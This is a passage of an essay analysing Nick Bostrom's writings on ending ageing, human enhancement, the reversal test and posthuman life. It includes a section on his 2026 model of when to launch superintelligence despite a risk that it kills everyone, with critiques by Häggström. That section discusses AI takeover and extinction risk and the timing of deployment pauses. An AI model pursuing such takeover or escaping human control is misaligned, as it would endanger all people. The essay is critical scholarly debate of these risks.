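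Some of the people in the fable defend the dragon because it keeps the population down. The swissmiss reader who worried about resources in 2007 also complained that people already live well beyond their productive years. Bostrom answers the complaint about productivity by saying that he wants to extend healthy life, since extra years of sickness would be pointless. He suggests that crowding might be eased if people had children later and less often, used resources more efficiently or eventually settled in space.

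If deaths from ageing stopped today, the world would have only about 41 million more people after a year, or half a percent of its population. That would bring population growth back to roughly its rate in 2000. The effect would build up over time, but birth rates would affect population size more in the long run. If each generation were a fifth smaller than the one before, all generations combined would never exceed five times the size of the first, however long everyone lived.

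Generational turnover is a harder problem, and Bostrom says less about it. Without ageing, the same people might hold on to professorships, land and dictatorships for centuries. The king admits at the end that "we have some reorganization to do", but he offers no solution. Bostrom's general reply is that societies exist for the benefit of their members, who usually benefit from staying alive. Term limits and wealth taxes could also redistribute some of the power and wealth that death redistributes now. Few people would introduce ageing into a world without it just to free up jobs. This argument resembles the reversal test that Bostrom later devised with Toby Ord.

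### Can anyone treat ageing?

In his talk, Bostrom wished "Godspeed" to Aubrey de Grey, who proposes to repair the damage that builds up in cells and tissues with age. In a note to the fable, Bostrom cites a straw poll that de Grey reported from a congress of gerontologists. Most participants thought it probable, or at least "not improbable", that comprehensive rejuvenation of middle-aged mice would be possible within ten to twenty years, but the twenty years have passed and it has not been achieved.

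The results in humans are modest. In CALERIE, a two-year American trial, healthy adults who cut their calories by about 12% aged 2% to 3% more slowly by one blood-based measure, but other such measures did not change. No published trial has shown that a drug or diet makes people live longer by slowing ageing.

In 2005, Bostrom acknowledged that experts disagreed about how long a cure would take and whether one was even possible. He argued that the search was still urgent because each year of delay would mean tens of millions more deaths. That is a good argument for funding research, even if the chance of success is fairly small, but a weaker one for accepting serious dangers to get a cure sooner. By 2026, Bostrom was considering a very serious danger of this kind.

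### Superintelligence as risky surgery

A week before the planned launch in the fable, the chief engineer tells the king that the missile is ready. Firing it at once would save 700,000 people. If it missed, a replacement would take four years, during which the dragon would eat about 146 million. The king tells her to check everything again. On these numbers, he is right to wait if the extra week lowers the chance of failure by more than about half a percentage point.

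In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers a similar choice about superintelligence, except that a failure could kill everyone. He responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and he takes the person-affecting view throughout.

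His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

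(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Nearly all of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If superintelligence only extended remaining life from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom next lets the risk fall as safety research advances. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit. If *p* is the risk today, *r* the rate at which it declines, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

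*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Bostrom also considers discounting, which gives less weight to years of life further in the future. For an initial risk of 50%, his model gives these results:

| Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years |
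| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 15 years |
| 20% | 7 years | 10% | 8 years |
| 90% | 20 months | 1% | 20 months |

Without discounting, waiting is not worthwhile if safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast. Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the distant centuries a successful launch would add, but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can have the opposite effect, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

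Bostrom bases his practical advice on a further assumption, that safety research will advance unevenly. Until an AI capable of becoming superintelligent exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it in their research, so he expects rapid gains for perhaps a year, followed by slower ones. A month's delay would therefore improve safety more just after the system exists than before. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could drive research into secret programmes or become a permanent ban.

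Bostrom calculates that if people could expect age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years for safer AI would expose them to less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Success for de Grey in treating ageing would therefore be a reason to develop superintelligence more slowly.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean more than 200 million deaths annually. The real number is 62 million, under 0.8% of the population, because most people die old. This difference can change the optimal delay. If the initial risk is 5% and falls by a fifth each year, the undiscounted formula gives no delay, but with the real death rate it gives a little over two years.

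### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's reply

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks the paper on more basic grounds, although he counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his own thinking about AI. He objects that it leaves out future people, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and he calls the passage that sets them aside "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom encourage a rush to superintelligence and then say that he was only exploring one ethical view. Häggström also expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. The paper does not discuss consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk.

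Bostrom has answered similar criticisms from other readers. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He described the paper as exploring what follows from one consideration that might form part of a more complete ethics, not as giving his overall verdict. He added that the 97% figure shows when life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable. On consent, he said that a patient can decide about an operation and still want someone to work out the odds. Bostrom also states in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

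This is a fair defence of the equations but a weaker one of the surgery comparison, which the paper presents without any such condition. A surgical patient risks one life and can refuse, whereas a launch would endanger eight billion people, including those who had said no. A footnote also allows the risk to stand for the share of humanity expected to die, so the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, which few would compare to worthwhile surgery.

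The two outcomes also differ in that only extinction rules out all later generations, which the model does not account for. Bostrom has left the analysis of timing on the impersonal view for future work. In "Astronomical Waste", that view led him to accept very long delays.

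## Changing human nature to make life better

A cure for ageing would lengthen life but might not make it much better from day to day. Bostrom spent two-thirds of his talk on the problem that "life isn't usually as wonderful as it could be", and he argues that solving it requires changing human biology. The best moments show how good life can be. Removing illness, cruelty and ignorance would help enormously, but it would not make all of life like those moments. He concludes that limited human capacities stand in the way and must be expanded.

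He adds that memories of the best moments fade, and that people in an ordinary mood can hardly recall how good or bad life can get. If he is right, most people judge their lives in a mood that makes the problem hard to notice.

The step about capacities is weak. People with ordinary human brains fall in love and lose themselves in work, so human biology already allows wonderful states but fails to make them last. Perhaps better jobs or more free time would make them more common. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) gives a reason to think biology limits these states, which is that people may be unable to stay intensely happy for long without becoming manic or losing touch with the world around them. A differently built mind might manage it, with rises and falls in pleasure guiding its behaviour as pleasure and pain guide ours. Bostrom offers this only as a possibility,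 and nobody has built such a mind.

### Clothes, coffee and reading

Bostrom says that when people think of altering human nature, they think of things like cosmetic surgery, steroids and Ritalin, which he calls "a pretty pathetic list". These help a few people with particular conditions, but many others are uneasy about them because they seem unnatural. Bostrom widens the list to include clothing, which he counts as a skin enhancement. He also includes caffeine and alcohol because they alter mood, contraceptives because they alter fertility, and learning to read because it changes the microstructure of the brain. He even counts institutions and forms of organisation.

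This argument refutes the idea that changing ourselves is wrong in itself, but it doesn't settle much about any particular change. Coats and gene therapy both count as changes, and approving of one doesn't commit us to approving of the other. A coat can be taken off, and people have had several thousand years to learn the effects of literacy, whereas gene therapy may be harder to reverse and its long-term effects may be less well known.

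Bostrom also asks why people want better memories or sharper minds. Partly they want to beat other people. To that extent these are positional goods, which benefit someone only because others have less, so that benefit would vanish if everybody received the same improvement. Height is a clear example. Bostrom and Ord (2006) accept in *The Reversal Test* that making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, since clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present size. They also quote Søren Holm, a sceptic about enhancement, who asked what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there.

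An Oxford education would confer no status if everyone had one, but it would still have other uses. Bostrom holds that understanding the world and other people is good in itself, and he bases his ethical case for enhancement on this. His division of goods into positional and intrinsic leaves out the practical benefit of better medicine for everyone if more people can do medical research well.

### The reversal test

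Bostrom and Ord suspect that much of the resistance to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of things. One of their examples is a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the one it already had. About 60% of the customers with reliable power chose to keep their service, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable one. Of the customers with unreliable power, 58% chose to keep their service, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's.

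The reversal test is meant to expose the same bias in ethics. Someone who thinks raising human intelligence would have bad consequences considers whether lowering it would also be bad. Most people think it would. Anyone who objects to both changes is committed to the view that average intelligence is at a local optimum, where a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a typical curve are local optima, so they need to explain why average intelligence would be one.

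Sometimes there is good reason to think a human trait is already close to ideal. Evolution has probably given humans about the right size of heart for their bodies. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this holds for intelligence, because the constraints that once limited it have changed. Large brains need a lot of food and make birth dangerous, but food is now easy to get in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans. People might also object that the transition would be expensive or risky, and Bostrom and Ord offer a stronger version of their reversal test for such cases.

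In one thought experiment, a chemical has entered the water supply and nobody can get it out. It will cause mild brain damage, lowering average ability from, say, 100 to 95. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds 5, so people take it and stay at 100. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, and ability will rise to 105 unless somebody intervenes. Almost everyone would find it absurd to put the poison back in the water to stay at 100. If letting ability rise to 105 is the better choice, with all its drawbacks and risks included, then it would apparently have been good to use the therapy even if the water had been clean from the start.

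This argument is hard to resist for a safe and modest improvement, at least where only consequences matter. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether some enhancements might be wrong for other reasons, and they assume safety, which real gene therapies would have to demonstrate. In a footnote, they concede that the basic test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. In another, they imagine the poisoning repeated many times, so that ability ends up far above today's level, and ask at which round people should have kept the brain damage.

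Even the repeated version needs a scale on which people can move up or down. A sense or emotion that no human has ever had is not on such a scale, so there is nothing to reverse. For such changes, Bostrom relied on the picture at the end of his talk.

### The larger space

The picture shows a space of possible modes of being, by which Bostrom means ways of living, experiencing, thinking and interacting with the world. The modes open to animals fill a small part of the space, and those open to humans lie within that part, since humans are animals. Around them he draws a somewhat larger sphere labelled "human +". Someone who lived for 200 years could live in ways and gain kinds of wisdom that nobody can today. Most of the space lies outside the "human +" sphere.

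In the 2008 paper, Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one of three general capacities (healthy lifespan, cognition and emotion) far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. He imagines a reader celebrating a 170th birthday, in better health than ever, speaking a language that has grown out of English and listening to music that is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak".

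The talk's best thought experiment also involves music. Bostrom suggests that humans can enjoy music because they happen to have special neural machinery for it. An equally intelligent species without that machinery would watch a concert, such as the one his audience had just heard, and see people making stupid movements, and it might be irritated. Yet that species might have some other faculty that lets it enjoy something wonderful that looks just as pointless to us. Evolution may not have equipped humans to appreciate everything worth appreciating.

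The example shows that failing to see the point of an activity is poor evidence that it has none. Bostrom later gives the real-life example of young children, who cannot understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. But humans already know music and love to be goods. The alien faculty is imaginary, so the thought experiment makes undiscovered values conceivable but doesn't provide an actual example of one. It is also unclear that lacking music harms the other species, any more than lacking genius harms most people.

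Bostrom then says that "we have no reason to believe" the larger space lacks extremely worthwhile modes of being. Taken literally, this proves little, since having no reason to deny something is different from having a reason to believe it. He gives a better argument in the 2008 paper, using a story about a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea stretching to the horizon, and concludes that so much land probably contains something valuable. Here the size and variety of the space give a reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe it contains such modes of being. If the human region is part of the larger space, as in the diagram, the best mode of being in the whole space must be at least as good as the best human one.

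Finding a better way of living is a separate problem, because a larger space of possible lives also contains more bad ones. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be "wretched and horrible". The tribe can recognise fertile land and walk home if there is none, but people who alter their own minds have to judge the result with those altered minds, and they might approve only because the alteration made them. If a drug left its users dull and thoroughly pleased with themselves, their satisfaction would be no evidence in its favour.

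Bostrom's main evidence is that people with unusual gifts tend to want more of them. A good musician usually works harder at music than someone with no ear for it, which suggests that musical ability remains valuable as it grows. He admits that he is relying on anecdote and personal observation, and that the musician may have become good because she already cared so much about music. He claims only that the whole argument is plausible, which is enough to justify exploring, provided people can turn back. This fits the talk's closing advice to proceed "slowly, carefully, with ethical wisdom and constraint".

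### Joe Bloggs and Joseph Haydn

Even if a posthuman life would be excellent, becoming posthuman might not be good for an existing person. Bostrom gives the example of an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who agrees that Joseph Haydn had the better life. If Bloggs turned into Haydn, he would lose his memories, goals and whole personality, so he would no longer exist to benefit from the change.

Bostrom replies that a person could become posthuman gradually, choosing each step and gaining new abilities while keeping her old ones, her memories and most of her friends. He compares this to growing up. An adult is very different from the infant she once was, yet we don't think it's bad for children to become adults. Anyone who holds a stricter idea of identity, under which the infant has not survived, must accept that losing one's identity in that sense is not a disaster.

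The comparison is helpful up to a point. Billions of people know what adulthood is like, but nobody has experienced posthuman life. Adults also have commitments that infants lack. In Bostrom's example, Bloggs has a wife who desperately wants him to stay human, and Bostrom grants that the change might then be bad for him all things considered. He claims only that for most people there is *some* posthuman mode of being that could be good for them.

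The safeguards are in tension with the diagram. They are easiest to satisfy near the human circle, where a person gets a better memory or another fifty healthy years, and become harder to satisfy as the changes get stranger. The values that Bostrom says we can't imagine presumably lie far from that circle.

### Kass, Fukuyama and Sandel

Critics of enhancement have usually worried more about what the changed person would become than about whether she survives. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes Leon Kass's warning that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might be too. Kass predicts that once people master their own nature, they will sink into mediocrity and drug-induced contentment, and that "Promethean man will become a contented cow". He refers readers to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

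Bostrom answers Kass's appeal to nature by pointing out that nature's gifts include cancer and dementia, and that human nature includes a susceptibility to murder and torture, so what is natural is no guide to what is good. The rulers in Huxley's novel deliberately stunt most of the population, which is the opposite of enhancement, and Bostrom would leave the decisions to individuals and families instead. This is a less complete answer to the worry about cow-like contentment, because people might choose it for themselves through individual prescriptions, without any world government. Bostrom expects that some will choose badly and would respond with education and persuasion, using the law only where they harm others.

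The political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears that changing human nature would threaten equality. He holds that all humans share some essential quality, which he calls "Factor X", that gives them the same high moral status. If we stop believing this, he argues, we take "a very perilous path". Bostrom answers that moral status is not a fixed quantity to be divided up. Western societies have extended it to women, men without property and non-white people, and could extend it again to posthumans.

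Those earlier extensions corrected false beliefs about who was inferior. Fukuyama's problem is how some people would treat everyone else if they really did become far more capable. Bostrom points out that laws already protect the weak from the strong, and that the tallest 90% could enslave the shortest 10% but don't. Being tall is not much of an advantage in politics, though, and he treats separately a being so capable that it could take over the planet. He says that whoever creates one must make sure it has humane inclinations, and that the programmer of a superintelligence should have to make a strong case that launching it is safer than not launching it.

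Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to the wish for control. He values openness "to the unbidden", an acceptance that we don't choose everything about our children. Bostrom and Ord note that he seems to think parents already have too much influence over their offspring. He therefore wants them to have less than they do now, so he may pass the reversal test. Bostrom does not answer the related complaint that wanting to be posthuman shows ingratitude or self-hatred, saying that his paper concerns only whether the resulting life would be good. Both men could be right, since a longer and cleverer life might be better to live even if the desire to engineer one's children is a fault in a parent.

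### The voles

Bostrom suggested that one fairly simple change might be to let people choose to keep romantic love from fading, perhaps with "a simple hormone". He said this had been done in voles, where a single gene could make a "naturally polygamous" prairie vole monogamous.

Bostrom named the wrong species of vole. The experiment used meadow voles, which are promiscuous, rather than their relatives, prairie voles, which are known for forming pairs. Six months before the talk, Jozefowicz (2005) had described both species correctly in *97*, a short item for *Discover* magazine.

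The study, *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species*, had appeared in *Nature* in June 2004. Lim, Wang and colleagues used a virus to carry a prairie vole gene into the brains of adult male meadow voles. The gene makes a receptor for the hormone vasopressin, and they targeted the ventral pallidum, a region involved in reward. Each male spent 24 hours with a receptive female, then had three hours to visit either her or a stranger. All 11 males with the extra receptors spent more time huddling with their partner than with the stranger, compared with 12 of 20 controls, about the number expected by chance.

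So one gene did have a striking effect, but on a narrow measure. The altered males did not retrieve or groom pups significantly more than the others, and huddling for an afternoon falls short of lifelong devotion. Even for prairie voles, *Medial amygdala ERα expression influences monogamous behaviour of male prairie voles* explains that "social monogamy" means lasting pairs and shared care of the young, and does not imply sexual fidelity. Lim and colleagues warned that a single gene "does not act alone" in complex social behaviour. This gene had its effect because meadow voles already had most of the necessary circuitry.

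Later research has complicated this picture. The evidence for vasopressin has held up fairly well, and *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* (2026) still reports that reducing its receptor in the ventral pallidum impairs bonding. But Vogel, Patisaul and colleagues found in *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles* (2018) that males of the faithful species vary widely in how strongly they bond, and that the density of the receptor explains little of this variation. Most of the genes examined in *Comparative neurotranscriptomics reveal widespread species differences associated with bonding* (2021) differ in activity between the two species even before mating. The evidence for oxytocin, the better-known "love hormone", has held up less well. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* (2022) reports that prairie voles bred without the usual oxytocin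 receptor still formed pairs, which surprised the researchers.

Swapping the species corrects Bostrom's sentence, but his guess that the human version is "probably not all that difficult" looks much too optimistic. The experiment also strengthened a tendency that a few meadow voles may already have had, and it does not show how to add a faculty that a brain has never had.

### After the problems are solved

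Bostrom returned to the third problem in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), subtitled "Life and Meaning in a Solved World". *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, a podcast interview by The Cognitive Revolution, presents the book as being about how people could find fulfilment once technology has dealt with their pressing problems. Bostrom proposed greater powers as the solution in 2005, but in the book they create a new problem, because nobody would need human effort in a world where advanced AI can do everything better. Paid work would disappear first, and then many leisure activities would lose their purpose, since someone who jogs to stay healthy, for example, could take a pill instead.

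Bostrom says such a civilisation could switch off the feeling of boredom, but he treats whether anything would still be worth being interested in as a separate question. That question is close to Kass's worry about the contented cow, and Bostrom takes it more seriously here than he did in 2005. He thinks a good deal would remain, including pleasure, beauty, and activities that people value for their own sake or take up because they matter to someone else.

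"Better Futures", a 2025 series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues, compares the importance of this problem with that of survival. It treats the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the value it could. The expected value is then 8% of the best possible. Removing all risk of extinction would raise that to 10%. Ensuring that a surviving civilisation achieved the best possible future, with the same risk of extinction, would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

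These inputs are guesses, and the calculation compares the size of the two problems but not how easy they are to work on. MacAskill and his colleagues do argue for the low 10%. They think an excellent future is a narrow target, because a rich and peaceful civilisation could still lose most of the available value through one moral mistake, such as being wrong about which beings matter morally. This is in tension with Bostrom's diagram, where the size of the unexplored space was the reason for optimism.

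The LessWrong author's objection applies here too, since people can keep improving their world as long as humanity avoids extinction. The essays reply that some early decisions may be almost as permanent as extinction, such as who settles other star systems or which values people build into powerful AI. The weight the third problem deserves now therefore depends largely on whether later generations will be able and willing to correct a mediocre start.
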